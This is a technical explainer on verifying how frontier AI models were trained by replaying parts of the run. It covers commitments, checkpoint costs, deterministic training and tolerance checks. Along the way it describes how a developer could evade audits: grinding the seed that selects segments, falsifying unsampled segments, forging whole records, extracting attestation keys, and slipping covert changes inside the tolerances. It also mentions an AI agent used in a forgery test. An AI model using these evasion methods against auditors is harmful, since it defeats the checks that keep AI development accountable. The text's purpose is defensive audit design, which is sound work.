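In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the specification, the root of the data and the root of the starting weights. At every training step, the developer adds a link to a chain. Each link is a hash of the previous link, the step number, and commitments to the new weights and the step's network traffic. Inserting, removing or reordering a step later would change every link after it. At the end of the run, the auditor signs the last link, which fixes the whole chain.

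The developer should not learn which segments the auditor will replay until then. A developer who knew the 28 segments in advance could compute those honestly and falsify any of the other 972, which would reduce the detection probability from 95% to zero.

If the auditor drew random numbers after signing, the developer might suspect it of deliberately picking the parts with the most valuable data. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the auditor therefore picks a secret seed before training and gives the developer a commitment to it. After signing the last link, the auditor reveals the seed, and a fixed public rule turns it into a list of steps. The commitment hides the seed from the developer during training and prevents the auditor from changing it after seeing the record. Nguyen and colleagues suggest taking the randomness from the next block of a public ledger.

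If the segments to replay are computed from the record itself instead of chosen by the auditor, for example by using the record's final hash as the seed, the developer may be able to manipulate the selection. A developer with 100 false segments has about a 5% chance of getting through 28 replays. It could change something harmless in the record, such as a comment in a log file, compute the new hash, and see which segments it selects. After about 20 attempts on average, it would find a version that selects only honest segments. Cryptographers call this grinding, and each attempt takes almost no compute. A scheme that derives the selection from the record has to include a secret the developer doesn't know, or limit the number of attempts.

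### What checkpoints cost to keep

The 405 billion weights of the example run take up 810 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. A checkpoint from which the auditor can continue training needs about 14 bytes per weight: two for the 16-bit value, four for a more precise copy that the optimizer updates, and four for each of Adam's two running averages. One such checkpoint takes up 5.7 TB, and 1,000 of them take up 5,700 TB, or 5.7 petabytes (PB).

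Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping only the weights, but for every one of the last 100 steps. This takes 81 TB, which they price at about $50,000 a year. If the auditor asks about one of those steps, the developer can load the weights and immediately repeat the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Repeating the update as well would require the optimizer state, which this scheme doesn't keep. The saved steps would cover only four minutes of the example run if 16,000 H100s worked at their peak rate, finishing a step every 2.4 seconds, or ten minutes at 40% of that rate. To check anything older, the developer has to replay the run from a permanent checkpoint.

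At the same price per terabyte, 5.7 PB would cost $3.5 million a year, or 3.5% of the run's budget, though slower storage should be cheaper. The developer can save money by keeping fewer checkpoints, but checking a single step then takes longer, because the auditor must replay, on average, half the steps between consecutive checkpoints to reach it.

| Steps between checkpoints | Storage | Storage cost per year | Average cost of checking one random step |
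|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 PB | $350,000 | $500,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.7 PB | $3.5 million | $50,000 |
| 100 | 57 PB | $35 million | $5,000 |
| 10 | 570 PB | $350 million | $550 |
| 1 | 5,700 PB | $3.5 billion | $100 |

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, give a formula for this trade-off. Suppose that saving one state costs γ, replaying one step costs ε, the auditor checks a share p of the steps, and the developer saves a state every N steps. Then:

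cost per training step = γ/N + εp(N − 1)/2

The cost is lowest when N = √(2γ/(εp)). (The solution printed in the paper has an extra term, which makes little difference when p is small.)

In the example run, storing a state for a year costs $3,500 and replaying a step costs $100. If the auditor checks 300 random steps, the total cost is lowest, at $14.5 million, when the developer stores a state about every 480 steps. Half of this pays for storage. Nearly all the rest pays for replaying the steps between a stored state and each chosen step, since replaying the 300 chosen steps costs only $30,000. If the developer keeps each state for one month instead of a year, the best interval falls to about 140 steps and the total cost to $4.2 million.

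Checking in instalments makes such short storage possible, because the developer can delete the unchosen segments right after each draw. Nguyen and colleagues found that on their small models this took 5 to 17 times less storage than keeping every checkpoint. Their instalments were whole epochs, but the developer of a large language model could commit to ten segments at a time. In the example run, the developer would hold about 57 TB for the current ten segments, plus about 180 TB by the end for the 28 chosen segments (each with its starting state and final weights). Storage would peak at around 240 TB instead of 5.7 PB.

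Deleting records during the run requires strict rules. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor commit to a separate seed before each window of steps and reveal it once the record of that window is fixed. The developer then has to answer before a deadline, while it still has the files. If it can't produce a chosen item, it fails the audit, and the auditor does not draw a replacement. Otherwise a developer could claim to have lost the files that would expose it. An honest developer whose disk broke would also fail, so developers would need to keep spare copies.

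### The cost of hashing during training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues plan to hash six tensors (large arrays of numbers) in every layer at every step: the layer's input and output, and four intermediate results from the attention mechanism, which relates the words of a text to one another. For a 405-billion-parameter model processing 2,048 tokens, these tensors total about 35 GB. The chips hash them during training. Reading the tensors from memory slows training by only 0.2%, but the prototype hashing program adds 1.6–3.3%. The researchers expect an optimised version to cut the overhead to 0.5–1.5%, or $0.5–1.5 million for the example run. Until that version exists, $1.6–3.3 million is the safer budget.

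They need these tensors for their cryptographic proofs. For an audit by replay, the developer can hash just the training state. The 5.7 TB state, divided among 16,000 chips, is about 350 MB per chip. At the hashing speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, 80–120 GB a second, this takes three or four milliseconds of a step that lasts at least 2.4 seconds, or less than 0.2% of the time. So the developer can hash the state after every step, even though it can't practically keep all those states. An auditor can then compare a replayed segment with the original step by step, as long as the training is exactly reproducible, which adds to the cost of training.

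### Replaying steps during the run

Liu and Sharma's software can check single steps without storing thousands of states, because it replays a step right after it happens, on the developer's own machines. They designed it so that researchers publishing a paper could prove which data they had trained on. At each step the software does the following.

1. Before the update, it records a compressed summary of the weights (a sketch), a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch.
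2. After the update, it records the sketch of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
3. It computes a random-looking number from the record so far, including the entries it has just made. This number selects about 1% of steps for replay.
4. If it selects the step, it restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared training code, and compares the sketch and the whole optimizer state. It also picks one weight at random and writes both versions of it into the record.

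The software can restore the earlier state quickly because it has just copied the old optimizer state to the host computer's memory and can recover the old weights by subtracting the latest update from the new ones.

Every entry contains a signature and a hash of the previous entry. The software signs each entry with a new key, derived from the last one by a one-way function, so someone who steals the current key can't work out earlier ones. To prevent grinding, the hashes include secret material that the developer can't see, and the verifier accepts only one attempt per run and treats an abandoned attempt as a failure. Large training runs sometimes crash, so an auditor would need to decide how to apply this rule to restarts.

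The record also contains a fingerprint of every fixed-length sequence of tokens in the training data. Anyone with a copy of a forbidden document can therefore look for it in the record without seeing the data itself, although a paraphrase would have different fingerprints. To stop a developer from hiding data in the training code, the software converts the code for one update into a self-contained program and measures its size.

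To make the sketch, which is the main new idea, the software multiplies every row of each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix Q with far fewer columns than rows. A change δ to a row of weights leaves the sketch the same only if δQ = 0. If Q has l columns, any l of its rows are almost certainly linearly independent, so no combination of them cancels out. A change that leaves the sketch the same must therefore alter at least l + 1 weights in the row. For a row of 16,384 weights, as in the largest Llama 3.1 model, and a sketch 1% as wide, the minimum is 165 weights. An edit to fewer weights changes the sketch, and the more weights an edit changes, the more likely a random comparison is to find one of them.

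Liu and Sharma prove that a record with k false updates passes with a probability of at most ε^k. In the worst case, and ignoring the tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography:

ε = 1 − p × (l + 1)/(number of weights)

Here p is the share of steps the software replays. The formula includes the fraction because each replay records only one randomly chosen weight, and the hardest change to detect alters only l + 1 weights. For a model as large as the example run's, the worst-case guarantee is almost worthless. With a replay rate of 1% and the sketch described above, the theorem guarantees a detection probability of only about four in a million, even if all million updates are false.

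Most false updates are far easier to catch than that. Training on different data normally changes nearly every weight, so the fraction is close to 1 and each false update has about a 1% chance of being detected, the same as when an auditor replays a random 1% of the steps. False changes to the optimizer state are just as likely to be detected, because a replay compares the whole state.

In practice, the assurance therefore depends on whether a developer can find a useful change that the sketch does not reveal. Liu and Sharma tried to find one by training a model with 100 million parameters to behave differently on one set of short texts and normally on another, while keeping the sketch as close as possible to the original. In some attempts they allowed only changes that would leave the sketch unchanged in exact arithmetic. The sketch still revealed every altered model they report, because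 computers round numbers, which left small differences in the sketch, and the comparison was strict enough to detect them. This is encouraging, but they tested only one kind of attack on a small model.

They also replaced, added and removed training text. With 1% of steps replayed, the software almost always caught changes as large as those that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The detection rates closely matched the theory.

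The performance tests covered models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training the largest, split across two chips, took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add about $19 million to the example run, compared with $1 million for replaying 1% of its steps from stored states. The slowdown could well be smaller on a big cluster, because the software does much of its copying while the chips wait for data from one another. But the example run has 200 times as many parameters and 8,000 times as many chips as the largest test, and nobody has tested the method near that scale.

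The larger problem for an audit is that the developer controls the machines, so the record is only as reliable as the attestation program that signs it. The security proof assumes that this program comes with a cryptographic proof that it ran correctly. To save time, the practical version instead uses an obfuscated program, which hides its secret keys in scrambled code. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot copy, alter or imitate this program. It also shares a Python interpreter with the developer's own code, with only what they call "best-effort" protection.

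As a basic security test, they asked an AI agent running the model Kimi K3 to forge a valid record, and it had not succeeded after eight hours. They did not carry out a full professional audit. A developer with a $100 million run at stake could try much harder. If it extracted the keys, it could sign an entirely invented record, including the replays, and the verifier would accept it. That risk may be tolerable for a research leaderboard, but an auditor enforcing a law or a treaty would also want replays on a computer that the developer doesn't control.

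### What an auditor can still ask years later

Cankaya suggests rechecking old records with better software, but this works only on records the developer has kept. With *Training Witnesses*, the training states are gone within moments, so a later auditor can search the data fingerprints or check that a released model belongs to the run, but cannot replay a step. If the developer has kept only the 28 segments that an earlier auditor chose, a new test can examine only those. However good the test is, a violation confined to one segment would have a 2.8% chance of being among them.

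The hashes take up so little space that the developer can keep them forever. An auditor can use them to check that a file is the original, but only if the developer has kept the file. Storing the 63 TB of data costs about $39,000 a year at the price used above, around 1% of the cost of keeping 1,000 checkpoints. If researchers discover in 2030 that some kind of text is dangerous to train on, an auditor could still search the committed data for it without replaying any of the run. A regulator could therefore reasonably require developers to keep the data for many years and the checkpoints for only a few months.

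With the code, data and seeds, a developer could in principle recreate any deleted checkpoint by training again from the nearest earlier one it still has. If it has kept no earlier checkpoint, it must start from the beginning, which for a checkpoint near the end of the example run would cost almost another $100 million. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that different types of chip add and round numbers differently, so an auditor who wants the recreated states to match the original hashes may also need working chips of the type the developer used.

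## Telling rounding differences from false records

A computer rounds after every addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, 256 + 1 + 1 can come to either 256 or 258 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. Just above 256, this format can represent only even whole numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 2, and then 256 + 2 = 258.

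Chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which makes these differences much smaller but does not remove them. A GPU, the usual type of AI chip, splits a long sum among thousands of units that work in parallel and then combines their partial sums. In some programs, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing and can change from one run to the next. Other programs always use the same order on one type of chip but a different order on another. Many operations do repeat exactly. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and gave an identical answer every time.

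Suppose a developer and an auditor start from the same checkpoint, but one number in the first gradient differs in its last digit. One weight then differs slightly after the update. Every calculation that uses this weight in the next step starts from a different number and may round differently, so more weights change. By the end of a 1,000-step segment, most of the weights may differ a little, even though both sides followed the same procedure.

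The developer can make the training exactly reproducible, so that any difference is an error, or the auditor can accept differences up to a tolerance. Exact reproducibility slows the training, but a replay then reveals any false step that changes the segment's result. A tolerance requires no change to the training, but some honest segments will fail and some false ones may pass.

### What exact training costs

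Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much exact reproducibility slows training, using a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. A training step took 1.6% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% longer with 4,096 and 8.2% longer with 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from attention in the backward pass, the part of a step that computes the gradient. Fixing the order of additions in the matrix multiplications lengthened the step by only about 0.8%. For the example run, slowdowns of 1.6–8.2% would cost $1.6–8.2 million.

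These measurements leave out tensor parallelism, which large runs normally use to split each layer among several chips. The chips then have to add up their partial results. When the researchers tested this addition separately, the fastest method stopped giving repeatable results for messages above 128 MB. The two methods that stayed repeatable lost 64% and 89% of the bandwidth. The better one could lengthen each step by another 6–10%, although the researchers expect the real effect to be small because chips can calculate while they exchange data. They have not yet measured this effect in a full training run. They think a purpose-built program could eliminate most of the loss.

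Attention can also now be made exactly reproducible with less slowdown. *DASH* (2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a standard attention program, reduces throughput by up to 37.9%, and that better scheduling makes the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) found that the deterministic modes of FlashAttention-3 and its successor, FlashAttention-4, took 24% and 19% longer than their ordinary modes. With FoldAttention's own method, a whole training step of a one-billion-parameter Llama model took within 0.5% of the time it takes with nondeterministic software.

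Some developers already train this way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes deterministic software for all of training "with minimal performance overhead", but gives no percentage. In the usual attention program, different parts of the chip add their gradients to one shared total in whatever order they finish. DeepSeek gives each part its own storage and adds the totals afterwards in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab has made its training software produce exactly the same numbers as the software that later runs the model, with a reported overhead of less than 5%, according to *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a set of technical notes on the company's work. The company's first release slowed text generation by 61.5%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Cursor's *Mixture-of-Kittens*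 describes a deterministic program for the most time-consuming layers of the company's coding model, which it trains on tens of thousands of GPUs.

These companies did this for their own purposes, not for auditors. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that exact repetition makes it easier to find faulty hardware and software, and to trace the cause of a sudden jump in the training error. If a developer already trains deterministically for such reasons, an audit that relies on determinism adds nothing to the cost of training.

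All of this software reproduces its results exactly only on the same type of chip in the same configuration. The auditor will have far fewer chips than the developer, so it also has to reproduce the order in which the developer's thousands of chips combined their gradients.

### Exact results on different chips

An auditor may not have the developer's type of chip, particularly years after the run. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) proposed an early solution. The developer calculates with more digits than it needs, rounds the result of each operation to the precision it wants, and continues with the rounded number. For example, if the developer rounds to whole numbers, 7.3000001 on one chip and 7.3000002 on another both become 7.

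The two chips can still disagree when a result lies almost halfway between two permitted values, since 7.4999999 rounds to 7 and 7.5000001 rounds to 8. In these cases, the developer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The extra digits slow the training, and the log has to cover every operation in the model, even if the developer is training only a small part of it.

RepOps, a library of mathematical operations from the company Gensyn, needs no log because it makes every chip calculate in the same way. Gensyn's researchers published it in 2025 with Verde, a system for settling disputes over a computation. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe how it removes the main differences between chips:

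- It adds numbers in one fixed order on all hardware.
- Some chips calculate a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. RepOps always rounds twice.
- Apple's chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes other chips do the same.
- Chips from different makers produce different random numbers from the same seed. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

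With this library, Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s and published all the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the data set, not on the number of chips. Anyone can replay a step on a single GPU or even a CPU. The single device does the work of the 48 chips one after another and adds up the gradients in the same order as the original cluster. The result should match the published hash exactly.

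On the 48 chips, exact training was 5.2 times slower than training with ordinary optimised software, not counting the time for hashing. The researchers kept the slowdown that low by using 8-bit whole numbers for much of the calculation, but after 400 billion tokens the model predicted text somewhat less well than a 16-bit version. With 16-bit numbers, exact training was 8.8 times slower on the 48 chips and 12.2 times slower on eight chips.

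The example run would cost 5.2 times as much, or $520 million instead of $100 million. An auditor would do much better to obtain the developer's type of chip, as long as both sides can trust the machines. RepOps makes more sense for a small public model that many volunteers want to check on their own computers.

### Setting a tolerance by experiment

When exact replay isn't possible, the auditor has to know how far apart two honest results can be. *OVIG* proposes measuring this by experiment. It is meant for companies that pay a contractor to fine-tune a model, so the contractor is the developer, and a committee is the auditor. The contractor saves the training state at regular intervals, and the committee checks randomly chosen intervals as follows.

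1. Load the recorded state at the start of the interval and replay the training to the end.
2. Calculate the gradient on one batch of data twice, once with the replayed weights and once with the recorded ones.
3. Subtract one gradient from the other, which gives a difference for every weight.
4. Sort the differences by size and read off 23 percentiles, from the smallest differences to the very largest. Do the same for the differences relative to the size of the gradient.
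5. Accept the interval only if every percentile is below its limit.

The limits come from calibration. Before the contractor starts, somebody does a short, honest training run, replays it on several types of GPU, and records the largest difference for each weight. The percentiles of these differences, multiplied by a safety factor of three, become the limits. The researchers tried this on ten types of GPU and found that calibrating for more than 100 steps hardly changed the limits.

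*Proof-of-Learning* compares the recorded weights with the replayed ones. Comparing gradients instead makes the check strictest for changes that affect the model's errors on the batch being replayed. If the two sets of weights differ by δ, the gradient changes by approximately H × δ, where H describes how sharply the model's error curves in each direction. A shift of 0.001 in a direction with curvature 100 changes the gradient by 0.1, while the same shift in a direction with curvature 0.01 changes it by only 0.00001. The check is therefore much less sensitive to changes that make little difference on that batch, even if they matter on other data.

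Percentiles help because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights. The committee doesn't have to compare every weight. For a matrix of 24.9 million weights, a random sample of 200,000 gave nearly the same percentiles about 200 times faster.

### How well the tolerance worked

The researchers first tried four simple ways to cheat: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision than declared, and slightly altering the data. They tested these on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator, and every attacked interval failed the check. The differences were typically about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit.

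*OVIG* then tested an attacker who knew its limits, stayed within them and tried to change the model's answers in 100 chosen cases. Without any check, the attacker succeeded in 86% of cases on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, and in all cases on the other two models tested. Under *OVIG*'s limits, the attacker never succeeded. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the manipulation. In a separate test without checks, the attacker changed all ten chosen answers, and overall accuracy moved by less than 0.1 percentage points.

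The same attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86% of the time against a test of whether the model remembers its declared data, and 64% of the time against a comparison with six honest copies of the training run. The third earlier method, from *Proof-of-Learning*, measures the distance between weights. It resisted the attack when the committee replayed one step at a time, but it weakened over longer intervals because honest replays drift further apart, which requires a larger tolerance. The table gives the attack's success rate against this method.

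| Steps in each interval | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | 60% |
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 100% |
| 100 | 13% | 5% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 11% | 100% |

The attack's success rate against the gradient limits was 0% for every model and interval length in the table. This is good evidence for using segments as long as the example run's 1,000 steps. But with 100 cases per model, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a stronger attack may exist.

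Saving the state every 2,000 steps instead of after every step reduced storage by a factor of 1,996, from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB. The example run already saves storage this way by keeping only 1,000 checkpoints. With intervals of 2,000 steps, a committee of five that checked 5% of a million-step run added 14.3% to the computation. If the committee checked the same 5% as single steps, the audit would take more than 15 times as much computation as the training, mostly because each member would have to load and authenticate a new state for every step. The researchers estimate that rounding logs would need 4.75 times as much extra computation as their method, and about 1,149 times as much storage and data transfer.

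These cost figures come from fine-tuning a single matrix of Qwen3-4B, about 25 million weights, with a simple optimizer that stores no state. They leave out the one-time calibration. The researchers claim to detect only "gradient-visible" deviations, those that push the gradient difference over the limit, and they exclude attacks on the optimizer state. That exclusion matters for large runs, which usually rely on an optimizer state. An auditor can also compare optimizer states but would need separate limits for them.

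In a frontier run, the developer may be the only party with enough suitable hardware to perform the calibration, and noisy results would give it looser limits. The auditor should therefore repeat at least some of the calibration to check that the developer did it honestly. At the example run's prices, replaying five segments on one type of chip would cost $500,000.

### False alarms add up

An honest segment sometimes fails because its rounding differences are unusually large. *OVIG* includes 31 tests of how often this happens when the committee reuses limits from one setting in another, such as a different data set, text length or type of GPU. Each test covered 1,000 honest segments, and 17 of the 31,000 failed, an average false alarm rate of 0.055%. The worst rate was 1.1%, when the researchers calibrated on mathematical problems and then trained on general instructions. When they swapped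 the two data sets, there were no false alarms.

If each honest check fails with probability f, independently of the others, then n checks produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n. For the numbers of replays that the example run needs to catch 100, 10 or 1 false segments with 95% probability, this gives:

| Segments replayed | Chance of a false alarm at f = 0.055% | Chance of a false alarm at f = 1.1% |
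|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 258 | 13% | 94% |
| 950 | 41% | over 99.9% |

The average of 0.055% is only a rough guide. One test produced 11 of the 17 false alarms, and the tests overlapped. For example, one honest run failed once under each of three different sets of limits. All 31 tests used intervals of one step, so they do not give a rate for segments of 1,000 steps.

Under the rules of *OVIG*, a contractor that fails a single interval loses its payment and part of its deposit. To calculate a suitable deposit, *OVIG* assumes that an honest contractor has a 0.5% chance of failing the audit. But one of its recommended audits has 25 checks, which gives an honest contractor a 1.4% chance of failing at the average false alarm rate and a 24% chance at the worst rate.

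An auditor who counts alarms and tolerates a few could easily confuse an honest run with one that has ten false segments. With 258 replays and a false alarm rate of 1.1%, an honest run would produce 2.8 alarms on average, and ten false segments would add only about 2.6 more.

Lowering the rate is difficult too. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 258 replays below 1%, the rate must be at most 0.0039%, or about one in 26,000. An auditor would need about 77,000 honest replays without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. If each replay were a full segment of the example run, the replays would cost $7.7 billion. An auditor who uses a tolerance therefore can't treat one failed check as proof of cheating, and needs a second, more precise check for the segments that fail.

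### When more samples don't help

A wide tolerance reduces false alarms but makes cheating easier to hide. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, studied this tradeoff in workflows that use a language model to answer questions. The model may word its answer differently each time, so an auditor can't expect an exact match. Instead, the auditor asks the question several more times, measures how far each new answer is in meaning from the recorded one, and accepts the record if the median distance is below a threshold.

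With a fixed threshold, this method accepted 44 of 45 honest answers and rejected 104 of 105 answers that belonged to a different question. But it also accepted 27 of 29 invented answers to the right question, even though the auditor repeated the question five times. More repetitions would only measure the distance more accurately, and it was already below the threshold. Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each answer, based on how much the repeated answers varied. This caught 19 of the 29 invented answers, while the best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers caught 9. But with only three repetitions, the separate thresholds rejected 3 of 15 honest answers.

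We can't infer much from the 27 in 29 figure about how many false training segments would pass, because two genuine answers can differ almost as much as a genuine answer and an invented one, while two faithful replays of a training segment differ only by rounding. In *OVIG*'s tests, the simple ways to cheat produced differences that exceeded the limits by a factor of hundreds or more.

The reasoning does apply to segments like Nguyen and colleagues' partly false one, which stayed within the tolerance. Repeating the same replay on such a segment would usually give the same wrong verdict.

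Setting the tolerance separately for each part of the run could also help. Honest gradient differences in *OVIG* were usually largest early in training and then shrank, so limits based on the first few intervals are looser than necessary later. For the example run, an auditor could divide training into four phases and calibrate each one on five segments. With one type of chip, this would cost about $2 million.

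Exact training avoids the problem because its tolerance is zero. For a run like the example, it would probably be the better purchase if the auditor can get the right chips. It costs $1.6–8.2 million at the measured rates and raises the sensitivity of every replay to practically 100%.

### Faulty chips and honest bugs

Exact training removes false alarms due to rounding, but an honest record can still contain errors. A damaged chip sometimes returns a wrong result without reporting a fault, a problem called silent data corruption. A program can also contain a race, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. In both cases the record doesn't match the declared computation, even though nobody tried to cheat.

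*OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner. During a training run on about a thousand GPUs, an alarm went off after more than 3,000 steps because the size of the gradients looked wrong. Engineers searched for the cause for five days without success. It was a race condition that altered a few rows of numbers on one GPU when a rare pattern of tokens appeared. The training error changed by only 0.00001 in the first affected step, but later steps spread the wrong numbers to most of the other GPUs.

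The researchers found the cause with OpGuard, which computes a short fingerprint of the data before and after each major operation in the model. It compares two runs of the same training and reports the first operation whose fingerprints differ. The researchers rejected tolerances because no single value works everywhere. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the model's raw output scores but indicate a serious bug when it appears in the training error. Over eight months at ByteDance, the system helped engineers diagnose 20 bugs, and in a separate mode it detected more than 21 cases of silent data corruption.

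These numbers do not give a rate per run, but even a few faults would matter in an audit. If five of the example run's 1,000 segments contained an unnoticed fault, 28 replays would have a 13% chance of including at least one, and 258 replays would have a 78% chance. A developer can reduce this risk by replaying some segments itself during training. Replaying ten would cost $1 million and could also reveal bugs that would otherwise spoil the model.

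### Investigating a mismatch

If an exact replay doesn't match the record, the auditor should first repeat it on another machine of the same type. If the new result matches the record, the auditor's first machine was probably at fault. If the two replays agree with each other but not with the record, the record almost certainly contains an error or leaves out a setting.

If the developer committed to a hash after every step, the replay shows which step first went wrong. The auditor has the correct state from just before that step and can rerun it alone. To find the first wrong operation within the step, the auditor needs something to compare the rerun with, such as fingerprints like those of Zhou and colleagues or the hashes that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose recording in every layer.

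The place where the error begins is useful evidence of its cause. A damaged chip or a race tends to affect a few numbers on one chip at first, while a batch of undeclared data would change the results from the first layer onwards on every chip that processed it. This isn't conclusive, because a developer could also change a few numbers on purpose. The auditor can test the suspected chip and replay other steps it computed. If the developer blames a bug, running the same code again should eventually reproduce it. Zhou and colleagues note that a training run repeats an operation thousands of times in each step, so even a rare race has many chances to occur. The auditor can also check whether the developer reported the fault before learning which segments the auditor had chosen.

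When a test allows a tolerance, repeating it is less informative, because a segment with unusually large rounding differences may fail every time. *OVIG* has each member of its committee replay the interval and follows the majority, which protects the contractor against one member's faulty computer but not against limits that are too strict for that interval. A better second test replays shorter stretches with tighter limits, since honest results have less time to drift apart. The developer can make this possible by keeping a few extra states within each segment until the auditor has finished with it.

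The computing cost of these investigations is small. At the worst false alarm rate, 258 replays would produce about three alarms, and replaying each one twice more would cost about $600,000, compared with $25.8 million for the original 258. The delay may be a bigger problem, because the auditor may need to examine the chip that computed the disputed step. Developers would have to keep suspect chips and their repair records until the audit ends, instead of returning the chips to the manufacturer.

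## Detecting records fabricated to pass spot checks

Sampling works well against a record that is mostly true, because enough random replays will probably include a false segment. But a developer could try to fabricate the whole record so that every segment passes. If this worked, replay would have zero sensitivity, and the auditor could replay all 1,000 segments without finding anything.

In the simplest fabrication, a developer hands over a finished model and claims that its weights are the random starting weights of a run that has not yet begun. The record contains no training segments, so spot-checking segments cannot expose the fabrication.

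Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, ask for two properties in a training record. It must be faithful, meaning the declared steps lead from each checkpoint to the next. It must also be unique, meaning the developer can't find different data that would actually produce the same weights in training. Replaying the steps tests whether a record is faithful, but not whether it is unique.

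Researchers have fabricated records that passed the early replay schemes, including the one in *Proof-of-Learning*. Auditors now have several more checks, but none has been proven to stop every forgery.

### How hard a forgery has to be

The "proof of training transcript" that Shavit asks for consists of rules for training and reporting, R, which the developer follows, and a checking procedure, V, which the auditor runs. V has to accept a true transcript with a probability above 1 − δ₁, where δ₁ is small. A forgery is a transcript that differs substantially from the true one, either in its settings or in the number of data items added or removed. The pair (R, V) is then:

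- J-efficient if V takes at most J time
- F-hard if no forging method that takes less than F time produces a transcript that V accepts with a probability above 1 − δ₂

δ₁ limits the false alarm rate of the whole audit, and δ₂ is the detection probability. An auditor who wants forgeries to pass at most 5% of the time sets δ₂ to 0.95.

The auditor wants a small J and a large F. For the example run, J might be $3 million of computing. F has to exceed whatever the developer would spend on a forgery. Shavit supposes that a developer might pay double the cost of a run to hide a violation, which would leave $100 million for the forgery alone. Neither Shavit nor Choi and colleagues could prove a value of F for their methods.

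This requirement is stricter than the one in *Proof-of-Learning*, where forging a record only has to take more work than honest training. A developer that knows the true history can also falsify only the parts it wants to hide, so the forged record may differ from the true one in only a few places.

Baker and colleagues point out that if the auditor can account for nearly everything the developer's chips did, the developer has little unrecorded computing time to prepare a compute-intensive forgery. The problem is then closer to Proof-of-Learning again, although the developer still knows the true history.

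### Starting weights and data order

Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights look random. Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose to stop a developer from choosing a convenient starting point. In their scheme, the auditor can regenerate the starting weights exactly, because the developer has to do the following before training:

1. Hash every item of training data.
2. Join the hashes, add a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hash the result. This gives the seed.
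3. Feed the seed into a public program that generates the starting weights.
4. Feed the seed into another public program that puts the data in a random order.
5. Set aside the last items in that order and never train on them.

The auditor can repeat these steps using only the hashes of the data. Hashing the example run's 63 TB takes about ten minutes on one chip at 100 GB a second, a rate within the range Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume.

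Like the seed that Shavit proposed, this one stops a developer from secretly building on an earlier model. The developer could still try different seeds to find one that leads to the weights it wants to explain, but Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would almost never work for a large network. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's outputs, so a layer of just 20 units has 20!, or about 2.4×10^18, equivalent arrangements. Training from a random start is equally likely to end in any of them, so it is very unlikely to end near one particular set of weights. Testing each seed would also require a full training run, which costs $100 million for the example run.

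This argument assumes that the equivalent arrangements are far apart, which isn't true of every model. In linear regression, for example, training leads to nearly the same weights from any starting point.

Fixing the data order in advance prevents a developer from forging a record by designing or arranging the data to push the weights in a chosen direction. To do that, the developer would have to know the weights when it uses each batch, but it must commit to all the data before the first step. It can't adjust the data afterwards either, because changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the entire order.

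In theory, someone might find data that pushes the weights in the same direction whatever their current values. Choi and colleagues knew of no way to do this. Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor could look for such data by checking whether the gradients in a sample are unusually similar.

This defence takes very little compute, but the developer gives up some flexibility. If it wants to add data halfway through the run, it has to commit to the new data and derive a new seed before continuing. The defence is only partly compatible with training on data in a planned order, such as from easy to hard, and it doesn't work for data that the model generates during training.

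### Checks on every segment

Some checks take so little compute that the auditor can run them on all 1,000 segments. Choi and colleagues select for replay any segment that looks odd in these checks, along with some segments chosen at random.

One check measures the loss (the model's average error) on the held-out data at every checkpoint. The loss normally changes smoothly, so a sudden jump suggests that two neighbouring checkpoints come from different runs. Another check compares how far the weights moved during each segment with how far they moved during nearby segments. When Choi and colleagues joined the records of two GPT-2 training runs, this distance jumped at the join. In the example run, 28 random replays would miss a single join 97% of the time.

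Both checks compare segments with one another, so they are weak against violations that affect every segment equally. Random replay is most effective against such violations.

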